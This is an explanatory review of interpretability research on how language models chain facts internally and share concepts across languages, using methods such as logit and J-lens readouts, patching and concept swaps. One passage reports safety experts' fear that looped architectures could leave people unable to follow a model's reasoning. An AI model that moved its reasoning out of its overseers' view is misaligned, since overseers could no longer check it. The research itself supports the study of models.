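The shortcut may be partly an artefact of the method. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a two-layer toy network with hand-set weights. The first layer checks whether input $a$ differs from $b$ and whether $c$ differs from $d$, and the second layer combines the results. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced the network's outputs perfectly without activating any second-layer features, so its circuit showed one step instead of two. The training penalty encourages this because an already active feature can write to later layers while barely increasing the penalty. In Google's Gemma 2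 2B, a cross-layer transcoder attributed nearly everything to features in the first two layers, while separate transcoders for each layer spread the attribution evenly across layers. This evidence is indirect, since nobody knows Gemma's true circuits. But this kind of bias removes intermediate steps, so it could create a false link from Dallas to Austin but is unlikely to explain the Texas step.

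The graph shows what information reaches the last position but not why the attention heads moved it there, because the researchers hold attention fixed. It also leaves the error terms' contributions unexplained, because those terms have no incoming links. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from these successes. The Dallas case therefore shows that a commercial model can chain two facts in one forward pass, but it is little evidence of how often models do so. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that several groups have re-implemented the method, with support for open models such as Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B, so outside researchers can now look for more cases.

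### Running out of layers

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) had already studied two-hop questions on a larger scale, in six open models with 32 to 80 layers from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Pythia families. They built 82,020 questions from Wikidata, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. If a model also completed "The spouse of Imagine is" or "The spouse of the performer is" with "Yoko Ono", they dropped the question for that model, because it could evidently produce the answer without chaining.

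To find out what a vector held, they inserted it into a separate prompt that gets the model to name and describe an entity. At the last token of "Imagine", this recovered the bridge entity (John Lennon in this example) in 46 to 75% of the questions the models answered correctly. In Llama 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the bridge entity first appeared there around layer 8 on average, and the answer first appeared at the end of the prompt around layer 17. In between, mostly in the middle layers, attention carried information from "Imagine" to the end of the prompt. At least one of three tests detected this transfer in 78 to 97% of the correctly answered questions.

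The order is less clear from the end of the prompt alone. In three of the six models, the bridge entity became readable there later, on average, than the answer. The two averages cover different sets of questions, so this doesn't refute the sequence, but the evidence for that sequence comes mainly from comparing the two positions.

Biran and colleagues focused on questions that a model got wrong although it could retrieve both facts separately. In four of the six models, the bridge entity appeared in later layers on these questions than on the ones the model got right. This suggested that it appeared too late for the model to complete the second step. For example, if the layers that can retrieve John Lennon's wife are fairly low in the network and the model identifies Lennon only above them, those layers can't use his name to retrieve her.

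They tested this idea with back-patching. They ran a prompt, saved the vector at one position after layer $l_s$, and ran the same prompt again with the saved vector inserted at the same position in an earlier layer $l_t$:

$$h_i^{l_t} \leftarrow h_i^{l_s}, \qquad l_t < l_s$$

The layers in between now process that information a second time. Although the procedure adds no training and no facts, it corrected 32 to 66% of the wrong answers for at least one choice of $l_s$ and $l_t$, depending on the model and the position. So in these cases the model already had what it needed, and the lower layers could supply something that the upper layers couldn't.

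These figures are best cases, because a question counted as repaired if any pair of layers worked. A 32-layer model has 496 such pairs, so some of the repairs may be luck. Biran and colleagues don't recommend back-patching as a practical way to improve answers, because nobody knows in advance which pair to use. The phrase "running out of layers" suggests that longer chains use more of a model's depth, but a later test on Llama 3.1 70B did not find this.

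### Chaining two tasks

A model may also have to chain operations it picks up from examples in the prompt. If the examples pair "hot" with "COLD" and "big" with "SMALL", it must find the antonym of a new word and write it in capitals. *Internal Chain-of-Thought* (2025) studied 15 two-step tasks like this.

To find the depth at which a model extracts each subtask from the examples, the researchers masked the examples so that the model couldn't attend to them from a chosen layer onwards. If the model still performs a subtask, it must have extracted that subtask in the layers below. Masking stopped disrupting the two subtasks of a pair at different depths, so the model doesn't extract the whole composite task at once. In logit lens readouts, the intermediate result also rose before the final answer.

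The masking result is more informative here, although it shows when a model has learned what to do, not when it carries out the task. When the task is to give an antonym in capitals, the lens can't easily distinguish an intermediate step from an early guess at the answer, because "cold" is both the result of the first operation and what a rough guess at "COLD" would look like. The California swap avoids this problem because Texas is not a rough guess at Austin.

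### Facts that models know but cannot chain

Models often learn two facts perfectly and still fail to combine them. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts, so that earlier training could not provide a shortcut. The models recalled every fact, but without a written chain of thought, their accuracy on questions that combined two facts from separate documents was no better than chance. Forcing a model to store first-hop facts in lower layers than second-hop facts did not help.

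The same failure occurs when models learn the facts from the start of training. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-2 models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. The models correctly answered 97% of one-hop questions, such as when someone was born, but only about 1% of two-hop questions, such as when someone's friend was born.

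Karmim and colleagues then added training text that stated two-hop facts about some of the people. Accuracy on two-hop questions about these people rose to as much as 76%, though the fine-tuning had included no questions about them. It rose only if some of the added text left out the name of the friend or enemy in the middle, and otherwise stayed at 2%. Accuracy on the remaining people stayed at 1 to 2% under all nine formats the researchers tried. They conclude that the models learned associations for particular people, not a general way of chaining facts. If so, even the 76% may come more from stored associations than from chaining.

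Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. They trained an eight-layer transformer on invented facts, each linking one entity to another through a relation. The model saw every fact by itself, but only some of the facts were also used in two-hop training questions. After long training, it could answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had been used in those training questions, even if the first had not. If the second fact had appeared only by itself, accuracy stayed near chance however long training continued.

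To see why, Zhang and colleagues first used the logit lens to locate the bridge entity. They found strong evidence for it by layer 5, at the position of the first relation. Above layer 5, at the position of the second relation, the signal for that relation's token weakened and the signal for the final answer strengthened. Layer 5 was therefore the transition between the hops.

They then replaced the layer 5 vector for the bridge entity with a vector for the same entity from a different fact. If the first hop produces a general concept of the entity, this swap should not change the answer. Early in training, it usually made the answer wrong. As the model improved on new two-hop questions, the answer stayed correct more often after the swap. So as the model got better at chaining facts, its representation of the entity came to depend less on how the model had arrived at it.

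The first hop therefore worked, and the failure came from what the upper layers had learned to do. Suppose the model is trained on a single fact, such as that Austin is the capital of Texas. The lower layers can find "Austin", and the upper layers only have to turn it into an output. In a two-hop question, the upper layers receive an internal representation of Texas and have to find the capital from that. If they were never trained to do this for Texas, having the fact in the lower layers doesn't help. Another measurement supports this explanation. For single facts, a linear map predicted the final vector almost perfectly from the vector at layer 5, so the later layers had little to do besides translation. The same kind of map did much worse for two-hop questions.

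Zhang and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they trained the upper layers further on unpractised facts, presented as internal vectors instead of tokens, and the model became much better at the questions it had been failing. Second, they trained a looped transformer, whose top four layers reuse the weights of the bottom four, so the output of the bottom layers goes through the same weights again. This model learned to answer all the types of two-hop question.

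This refines the idea of "running out of layers". Zhang and colleagues' model had enough layers for a second hop, but the remaining layers couldn't perform it for every fact. A loop sends the bridge entity back through layers that can, as back-patching does by hand. This may also explain why Balesni and colleagues saw no improvement when they changed where the model stored its facts. Storing a fact in the right layer is of little use if training never required that layer to retrieve it from an internal vector. But the direct evidence comes from small networks, most of it on artificial data, and large models may also fail for other reasons.

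At least one failure is unrelated to where a model stores facts, because it occurs even when the prompt supplies them. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models on prompts that gave three people's birth years, listed three pairs of people born in the same year, and ended with a question whose answer required combining two of these facts. No model reliably beat the 33.3% accuracy expected from guessing, even with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training. The largest models showed early signs of doing better, but most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of background text.

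### Accuracy without written reasoning

The best commercial models do much better than these experiments might suggest, though their accuracy depends heavily on the question. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang and colleagues (2025) excluded questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training data. Among questions for which a model knew both facts, the best models combined them 80% of the time when the bridge entity was a country, but only 5% of the time when it was a year. The Taq-i Kisra prompt, whose bridge entity is Iraq, is therefore of the easiest kind.

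Greenblatt, in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, built a harder set of questions from facts that models already know. One asks who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year equal to 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. He chose combinations unlikely to occur in training data, and a model that always gave the most common answer would score below 5%. The models had to answer immediately. In some runs, he added the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question as filler.

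| Model | Filler | Two-hop questions correct | Three-hop questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | no | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | yes | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | no | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | yes | 60% | 34% |

GPT-4, from 2023, scored 9.7% and 3.9%, and no model did much better than chance on four hops. The Gemini figures are a little uncertain. Google doesn't let users switch off the model's written reasoning, so Greenblatt had to suppress it indirectly and might have missed some.

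The filler numbers help even though they contain nothing about the question. They give the model more positions at which to work on it, but no more layers. However long the filler is, information can pass through each layer only once on its way to the answer. If depth were the only limit on these models, filler shouldn't help, so some of their failures must have another cause. Perhaps a lookup that fails at one position sometimes succeeds at another.

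Greenblatt also compared steps a model can take in parallel with steps it must take in order. When asked to add two numerical facts, such as the ages at which two people died, Gemini 3 Pro was right 89% of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 86%. When asked instead for the chemical element whose atomic number was the sum, their accuracy fell to 36% and 7%. Both models surely know the elements, so they seem to struggle to start another lookup from a number they have just computed. Opus 4.5 could follow two or three hops perfectly when Greenblatt put tables of all the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated the problem several times. The near-chance results in *Physics of Language Models* therefore do not show a general limit on chaining facts within a prompt.

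OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 model, can chain more hops. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani compared it with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 prompts, collecting at least 20 answers per prompt from each model. OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens for any answer. Four of the prompts involve an inventor who has a capital city's airport named after him. They ask for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in his surname, and they differ in how they identify the capital.

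| How the prompt identifies the capital | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, by name | 100% | 30% |
| the farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| the same, on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| the same, on the longest river through Albert Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly obscure, and Sol's at two or three. He wrote the questions himself, so Astra is unlikely to have memorised the answers, but 24 prompts are a small and informal sample.

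Astra reportedly uses a looped transformer, which alarmed several AI safety experts, according to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms AI safety experts* (2026). They feared that other companies would extend the technique until people could no longer follow any of a model's reasoning steps. Subramani suspects that the loop explains much of the improvement, because it gives the model several chances to retrieve facts from its early layers. He doubts that extra depth alone explains it, because he estimates that Astra's total depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. OpenAI attributes the improvement to a more intelligent model, not to the loop. Astra and Sol differ in too many ways for this comparison to show whether the loop is responsible, but the loop would help for the reason that Zhang and colleagues found in their small networks.

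## One concept shared by several languages

When Claude 3.5 Haiku infers Austin from Dallas through the intermediate step of Texas, the prompt, that step and the answer are all in English, so it is hard to tell whether the model is using the concept of Texas or just the word. Translation makes it possible to distinguish the two. If a model is translating the French word "fleur" into the Chinese "花" and the English word "flower" appears in a middle layer, that word comes from neither the prompt nor the answer.

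### English words on the way to Chinese

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) looked for English words inside Llama 2 while it worked in Chinese. Meta had trained the model on text that was about 90% English. To write prompts with an obvious answer that belonged to only one language, they searched the model's vocabulary for single-token Chinese words with a single-token English translation, and found 139. Each translation prompt gave four French, German or Russian words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth word for the model to translate. In two other tasks, the model had to repeat a Chinese word or fill a gap in a Chinese sentence. At every layer, they applied the logit lens to the last position and compared the probabilities of the correct Chinese word and its English equivalent.

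In the translation and gap-filling tasks, neither the English word nor the Chinese word had any noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. Around the middle, the English word's probability rose sharply and then declined. The Chinese word's probability overtook it and spiked in the last five layers. The pattern was the same in models with 32, 40 and 80 layers. When the model only had to repeat a Chinese word, the probabilities of the Chinese and English words rose together.

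This looks as if Llama 2 translates into English first and then into Chinese. Wendler and colleagues preferred a different explanation, based on what the lens leaves out. The lens misses any part of the residual stream that is perpendicular to all the token vectors in the unembedding. To estimate how much it misses, they compared the stream $h$ with the token vectors $u_t$, relative to how closely the token vectors align with one another:

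$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{t}\,\cos^2(h,u_t)}{\operatorname{mean}_{s,t}\,\cos^2(u_s,u_t)}$$

In the 80-layer model, $E$ stayed near 20% until about layer 70, then rose to 30% as the readout switched from English to Chinese. So in most layers, little of the vector was related to the next token.

They divided the computation into three phases. In layers 1 to 40, the model combines tokens into words and larger units, and the lens returns almost random tokens. In layers 41 to 70, the stream is in a "concept space", where the vector for a flower lies near the words for "flower" in many languages. It lies nearest to the English word because the model saw so much English in training. In layers 71 to 80, the model turns the concept into a word of the target language and discards the rest. On this account, the model works with concepts that are biased towards English.

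A low $E$ is weak support for this, because it doesn't show what the rest of the vector contains. To find out whether the model has a concept separate from any language, researchers have to change the concept without changing the language, or the reverse.

### Changing the concept and the language separately

In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) copied vectors between translation prompts in the 32-layer Llama 2 7B. In a typical pair, one prompt was for translating "book" from German to Italian and the other for translating "lemon" from French to Chinese. They copied the vector at the last position of the book prompt into the same layer of the lemon prompt. When they did this at any layer up to 11, the model still favoured the Chinese word for "lemon". From layer 12 to layer 16, it favoured "limone", the Italian word for "lemon". After that, it favoured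 "libro", the Italian word for "book". The last position therefore holds the output language several layers before it holds the concept, and in the layers between, a patch can change the language without changing the concept.

To change only the concept, they instead patched the last token of the word to be translated, from a chosen layer upwards. When they started at layer 15 or below, the model gave the Chinese word for "book".

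The model could do this in two ways. It might represent "book" in the same way whatever language the word came from. Or it might keep a German version of "book" and have a separate mechanism for each pair of languages. Suppose the vector for concept $C$ in language $\ell$ is a sum of two independent parts, $z_C + z_\ell$. Averaging over $k$ languages then leaves the concept intact:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(z_C + z_{\ell_i}\big) = z_C + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{\ell_i}$$

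Dumas and colleagues averaged the vectors for a concept over five prompts with different input and output languages, then inserted the average into a French-to-Chinese prompt. The correct Chinese word became more likely than with a vector from a single prompt. If concept and language were entangled, the model should have been unable to translate the average. Averaging over different prompts in the same pair of languages brought no such gain, so the benefit came from mixing languages. The results were the same in several other models, including Aya 23 8B, a model trained specifically to be multilingual.

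Translation quality also suggests that models don't need a separate mechanism for each language pair. *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) predicted how well Llama 3.1 8B translates between 18 languages from its scores on a knowledge test in the source and target languages. The two scores explained 73.9% of the variance, and adding their product raised this only to 74.1%. The product is a crude measure of effects specific to a pair, but a statistical model with one number for each source language and one for each target language, and none for individual pairs, explained 93% of the variance.

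Lindsey and colleagues separated three parts of a computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and used attribution graphs to find the features involved. Of the 27 features that they had labelled multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts. The researchers then replaced one part at a time:

- **The operation.** Antonym features are active in the middle layers at the last position. When the researchers replaced them with synonym features from an English prompt, Haiku gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt.
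- **The concept.** Early features on the word "small" represent size. When the researchers replaced them with heat features from the English word "hot", Haiku gave the opposite of "hot", again in the language of each prompt.
- **The language.** Features in the first few layers at the last position detect the language of the text. When the researchers replaced them with those for another language, the answer came out in that language.

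The synonym features had to be about four times as strong as normal before the answer changed, which makes the result weaker evidence of how Haiku works without intervention. But the threshold was similar in all three languages, as one would expect if the languages share the mechanism. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports a related swap on a Chinese antonym prompt in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

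One antonym prompt is weak evidence of how widely languages share features, so Lindsey and colleagues also compared the features active on paragraphs and their translations. Overlap was low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle. Haiku shared more features between languages than a smaller model did, especially between languages with different scripts.

### The semantic hub

*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) proposed that this sharing extends beyond languages. The name comes from a neuroscience theory in which one region of the brain integrates meaning from sight, hearing and other sources. Under the hypothesis, inputs with the same meaning should have similar vectors in the middle layers, whether they are text, code, images or sound, and the logit lens should decode these vectors into words in the model's dominant language.

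A comparison of 5,260 English sentences with their Chinese translations found that, in all four models, the vectors for a sentence and its translation were more similar than those for unrelated sentences, most clearly in the middle layers. The same study then ran Llama 3, which was trained mostly on English, on 1,000 passages from Chinese Wikipedia. Between layers 17 and 31, the lens gave the English translation of the next token a higher probability than the Chinese token itself, so the pattern in Llama 2 is not limited to word lists.

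In Baichuan-2, which was trained mostly on Chinese, English text produced Chinese readouts in the middle layers. BLOOM, whose training data was more balanced, had no clear dominant language there, and the lens returned mostly meaningless symbols. BLOOM still gave translations similar vectors, so a model can share representations between languages even when those representations don't look like English or any other language the lens can decode.

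To test whether models use the shared space, Wu and colleagues steered Llama 3 as it continued Spanish and Chinese texts. A vector from the English words "Good" and "Bad" changed the sentiment about as effectively as one from the corresponding Spanish or Chinese words. They also used English number words to steer sums such as "4=1+", which the model should complete with "3". When they added the difference between the vectors for "two" and "three" at the plus sign, the model wrote "2+1" instead in over 90% of such sums at the best steering strength. The change from "3" to "2" shows that an English word vector can alter a calculation written in digits. Wu and colleagues took the extra "+1" as a sign that the edit had changed the model's reasoning, but the model may only have been completing the sum after writing "4=1+2".

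### Thinking in English, or in concepts close to English

None of these interventions rules out that the models represent concepts in English. If Llama 2 converts every foreign word for "book" into an English representation, then the five vectors that Dumas and colleagues averaged were already English, and their average would also work well. The absence of mechanisms for particular language pairs doesn't rule this out either, because a model that always translated through English wouldn't need them.

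In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) argue that the models do. They had four large models write sentences in Dutch, French, German and Mandarin, and used the logit lens to check whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in earlier layers. For Mandarin, it appeared for 71% of words in Gemma 2 27B and 41% in Aya 23 35B, the most multilingual of the four. They then steered the models towards topics such as animals. Vectors from English sentences worked best, even when the model was writing in another language. They argue that the source language should make little difference if the concepts were language-neutral.

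The steering result is their best evidence, but it has another explanation. A model trained on far more English than other languages probably represents English sentences more accurately, so they may yield a cleaner vector for the same language-neutral concept. Their lens results also fit poorly with the idea that the model composes a sentence in English and then translates it. Nouns and verbs often appeared in English first, but in Llama and Aya, words such as "the" and "of" rarely did, even though an English sentence would need them.

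The lens also exaggerates the role of English. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) compared it with the tuned lens and with a classifier that assigns each vector to the language whose vectors it most resembles. On the same exam questions, the plain lens gave English much more probability than the other methods, which favoured the language of the question. The tuned lens isn't a fair test here because it is trained to predict the final output, which could hide a real English stage, as Wendler and colleagues had pointed out. The classifier avoids this problem, but it might respond to traces of the input language unrelated to the concept.

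Readouts in an unexpected language are harder to explain as hidden translation. In *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026), researchers gave a model English audio clips and English prompts. Among the top middle-layer readouts that were real words, 52.6% were English and 38.5% were Chinese. For a music clip, the readouts included the word for music in English, Chinese, Spanish, German and Italian. Producing an English answer did not require translating English into Chinese, so the simpler explanation is that a concept lies near the words for it in several languages.

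To decide between the two views, an experiment could take a concept from English text in one case and from other languages in another, then have the model express it in a third language. If concepts are stored in English, the vector from English should work best, because it needs no conversion. Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, came close to this with EuroLLM-1.7B, a small model whose training text was up to half English. They used the patching method of Dumas and colleagues on 256 pairs of concepts, comparing a vector from a prompt that copied an English word with an average over up to 42 language pairs that excluded English. When the model had to answer in Chinese or Russian, the average worked as well as the English vector or better. The two were similar from early in training, so the model doesn't seem to have built English concepts first and generalised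 them later.

This counts against storage in English, but the comparison isn't quite fair. The English patch came from one language pair, while the other was averaged over many, which removes ambiguity. For example, the French "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado". EuroLLM translated it as "avocado" without a patch and as "attorney" with the average, because the other languages have separate words for the two. English words can have several meanings too, which may have made the English patch less effective. A fairer test would use only words with a single meaning and compare English with one other language at a time.

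Wendler and colleagues' view that models use shared concepts that lie closest to English therefore has more support, at least for simple words. Lindsey and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about Haiku, describe English as its default output, and suggest a reason. Haiku's multilingual features for "large" have stronger direct connections to English output words, while output in other languages depends more on additional features for saying the word in that language. This would explain the English readouts, because the logit lens skips the later layers and therefore picks up the direct connections but not the extra step into French or Chinese.

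Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, found further evidence that models select English as the output language separately from the content. They chose sentences that the 34-layer Gemma 3 4B translates well in one direction and badly in another, and patched the vector at the last position from the good run into the bad one. When the good run was a translation into English, patching at layer 16 usually switched the output to English, and a vector from an unrelated sentence worked equally well. Using the vector from the matching sentence helped only from layer 17 onward. In a reading test, patching from a run with the correct answer raised accuracy from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17, while vectors from other questions left it near chance. Switches to most other languages, such as from Khmer to Chinese, took effect only around layers 22 to 24 and succeeded less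 often. These effects appeared in the same order in Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

The early signal came from runs with an explicit request for English, so the patches show when that request takes effect. They don't show that a model asked for Khmer also starts out in English, though Qian and Scherrer interpret the signal as a default towards English.

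## Reading and swapping intermediate concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Researchers needed a trained transcoder with 30 million features to swap Texas for California inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. Copying a vector from another prompt takes no such training, but it also transfers everything else that differs between the prompts. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic found a method that takes less computation than training a transcoder and is more selective than copying a vector. They calculate one direction for every token in the vocabulary from the model's own derivatives, and use these directions to read and swap intermediate concepts. Most of their experiments are on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with checks on the smaller Haiku 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5. They compare their findings to the "global workspace" in a theory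 of human consciousness, but take no position on whether the models have experiences.

### From the logit lens to the J-lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects the logit lens for what the remaining layers do on average. Suppose the residual stream at position $i$ changes slightly after layer $l$. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final stream at position $i$ and, through attention, at later positions $i'$. A Jacobian is the matrix that records how fast each coordinate of the final stream changes with each coordinate of the earlier one. The researchers averaged these matrices over positions in 1,000 text sequences of 128 tokens each:

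$$J_l = \mathop{\mathbb{E}}_{\text{texts},\; i' \ge i}\left[\frac{\partial h_{i'}^{L}}{\partial h_i^{l}}\right]$$

To read a layer, they apply this matrix and then the usual unembedding:

$$\mathrm{lens}_J(h^{l}) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_l\,h^{l})\big)$$

If $J_l$ were the identity matrix, this would be the logit lens. For Sonnet 4.5, the researchers took derivatives of the second-to-last layer instead of the last, which made the readouts slightly cleaner.

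Averaging over many texts removes effects that are specific to one prompt. In a question about legs, the concept "spider" makes "8" more likely, but over ordinary text its most consistent effect should be to make the word "spider" more likely at some point. Including later positions also matters, because a lens that considers only the next token can easily miss a word that is unlikely to come next but likely to come soon. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, gives the example of "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", where the model looks up "basketball" at the token "Jordan".

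The tuned lens, from *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, also inserts a matrix before the unembedding, along with a bias vector:

$$\mathrm{lens}_T(h^{l}) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_l h^{l} + b_l)\big)$$

The tuned lens learns $A_l$ and $b_l$ that bring the readout at each layer as close as possible to the model's final prediction. This makes it the best of the three lenses at predicting the output, but it also tends to make it skip intermediate concepts. On a question whose answer was the colour of Mars, the J-lens returned "color", "Mars" and "red" in successive layers of Sonnet 4.5. The logit lens also found "Mars" and "red", but before 58% of the model's depth it returned fragments such as "valea". The tuned lens returned "red" from 38% onwards. In the first third of the model, its advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from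 the bias $b_l$, which is the same for every input.

Nanda explains why derivatives work better here than a fitted map. A fitted map learns what the final layer usually contains when a concept is present in a middle layer, including what later layers tend to compute from it. A derivative measures the effect of a change too small to trigger those computations, so it more closely reflects what the residual stream contains at that layer.

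To compare the lenses, the Anthropic researchers wrote six sets of prompts, each with a known intermediate concept, and checked how high each lens ranked it. The J-lens did best on all six sets, although its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-hop questions. The tuned lens came last. The researchers also removed each lens's direction for the concept from the stream to test whether the model uses it. On two-hop questions, removing the J-lens direction changed the output about twice as much as removing either of the other two.

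### The J-space and the coordinate swap

The J-lens vector for token $t$, written $v_t$, is row $t$ of the matrix $W_U J_l$. Apart from the normalisation, the lens scores each token by the dot product $v_t \cdot h$.

The vocabulary has more tokens than the stream has dimensions, so combinations of these vectors can produce any state of the stream at all. To single out a smaller set of states, the researchers allow only a few vectors at a time and no negative amounts. They call this set the J-space:

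$$\mathcal{J}_k = \Big\{\textstyle\sum_{t \in S} c_t\, v_t \;:\; |S| = k,\; c_t \ge 0\Big\}$$

Usually, $k$ is 25 or less. The J-space component of a vector is the nearest point in this set, found by an approximate search. Subtracting that component from the vector gives the remainder.

To exchange two concepts, the researchers first measure how much of each the stream contains. Let $V = [v_s \; v_t]$ hold the J-lens vectors for the original concept $s$ and its replacement $t$. The two vectors are usually not perpendicular, so the coordinates come from the pseudoinverse $V^{\dagger}$, which separates their contributions:

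$$c = V^{\dagger} h, \qquad h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big)$$

where $\sigma$ exchanges the two entries of $c$. If the stream held 3 units of "spider" and none of "ant", it would afterwards hold 3 units of "ant" and none of "spider". Any part of the stream perpendicular to both vectors stays the same. Unlike patching, the swap needs no second prompt, and it adds the new concept in the amount that the model had given the old one.

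### Swapping intermediate concepts

Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers "8", and the J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant" at every position, the model answered "6".

A similar swap changed a planned rhyme. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," the lens showed "fight" before the model began the next line, "Prepared to face the coming fight." Swapping in "light" made the line end in "morning light" instead. A vector that only promoted the word "light" would not have also changed "coming" to "morning".

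The researchers then tried 50 two-hop prompts, replacing the true intermediate concept with one chosen at random from the same category. The swap made the answer matching the replacement the model's top prediction in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. This result agrees with the California swap, which used a very different method, so the intermediate step is unlikely to be an artefact of either method.

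These results could also arise without any chaining. The vector for "Paris" might be roughly the vector for "France" plus a direction for being a capital. As Nanda points out, a model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne could then find "something French" and "a capital" in parallel and add them. Swapping France for China would change the answer because the France vector would be part of the Paris vector.

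In that case, swapping the answer directly should start to work at about the same depth as swapping the intermediate concept. In Sonnet 4.5, the intermediate swap started to work earlier, by a median of about 17%. In the layers where "France" was present but "Paris" was not yet, changing the country worked better than changing the city, as chaining predicts.

Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia repeated many of the experiments on Alibaba's open model Qwen 3.6 27B, where this comparison gave the opposite result. Swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. Nanda suspects that the two-hop questions Qwen could answer were too easy and included many pairs like France and Paris, whose vectors are related. If so, a successful swap is not enough to show that the model reached the answer through the intermediate concept, and every such experiment also needs to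 test swapping the answer.

### Three numbers in order

Arithmetic is a stricter test because the steps have a fixed order. To answer "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" from left to right, a model must compute 21, then 42, then 49. In Opus 4.5, the J-lens showed none of these numbers in the first third of the network. Then 21 reached the top of the readout about 71% of the way through the network, 42 at about 79%, and 49 only in the last few layers.

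The researchers checked this order without using the lens. For each value of an intermediate result, they averaged the stream over many prompts with that value. They then added the difference between two of these averages to the stream at a single layer. Changing 21 altered the answer only around 71% of the way through the layers, changing 42 only around 79%, and changing 49 only near the end. Once the model had used a number, changing it no longer affected the answer.

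Swaps in Sonnet 4.5 show what the model does with each number:

| Concept in the stream | Replacement | New answer | Calculation it matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 63 | 133 | 63 × 2 + 7 |
| 42 | 63 | 70 | 63 + 7 |
| doubled | tripled | 70 | 21 × 3 + 7 |
| 4 or 17 | another number | still 49 | none |

Swapping in 63 led to different answers depending on which number it replaced, so later layers were calculating with 63 rather than just repeating it. The third row is an unusually clear case of composition, because the model combined the prompt's multiplication sign and 2 into "doubled" before applying it to 21. The number 2 never appeared by itself in the part of the calculation that the J-lens could name.

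The last row shows that the lens misses some of the model's computation. The model must have used 4 and 17, but swapping their J-lens vectors had no effect, so the first addition seems to happen outside the J-space. In an attribution graph with J-lens vectors as nodes, most of the influence on the output also passed through the remainder outside the J-space. The arithmetic and rhyming results also failed to replicate in Qwen, which Nanda thinks could be because Qwen is a weaker model or because the experiment had errors.

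### One country, many questions

If later layers share a representation of a country, changing it once should alter the answers to many different questions. The researchers made the same change, swapping the representations of "France" and "China", in prompts about France's capital, language and continent. Sonnet 4.5 answered with Beijing, Chinese and Asia. If the model had kept a separate representation of France for each kind of question, the swap should have changed at most one answer.

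The researchers then extended the test to four categories (countries, months, animals and number words), with four questions and 12 pairs of concepts for each category. The swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the swap's strength.

Most of these successes came from swapping countries, which worked in 42 of 48 cases at normal strength. Swapping months worked some of the time, animals rarely, and number words never. Swaps tended to fail when the original concept was only weakly present in the J-lens. This is strong evidence that Sonnet 4.5 has a shared representation of countries, but weak evidence that it represents most concepts this way.

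Swapping failed with number words but worked well with 21 and 42, which the model had computed in the arithmetic prompt. The numbers that resisted swapping in that prompt were, like the number words, supplied by the prompt itself. Perhaps the model reads small numbers straight from the input in a format that the J-lens doesn't capture. The researchers leave open whether the model calculates with them outside the J-space or represents them in directions that don't match the number tokens.

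### Dividing a concept in two

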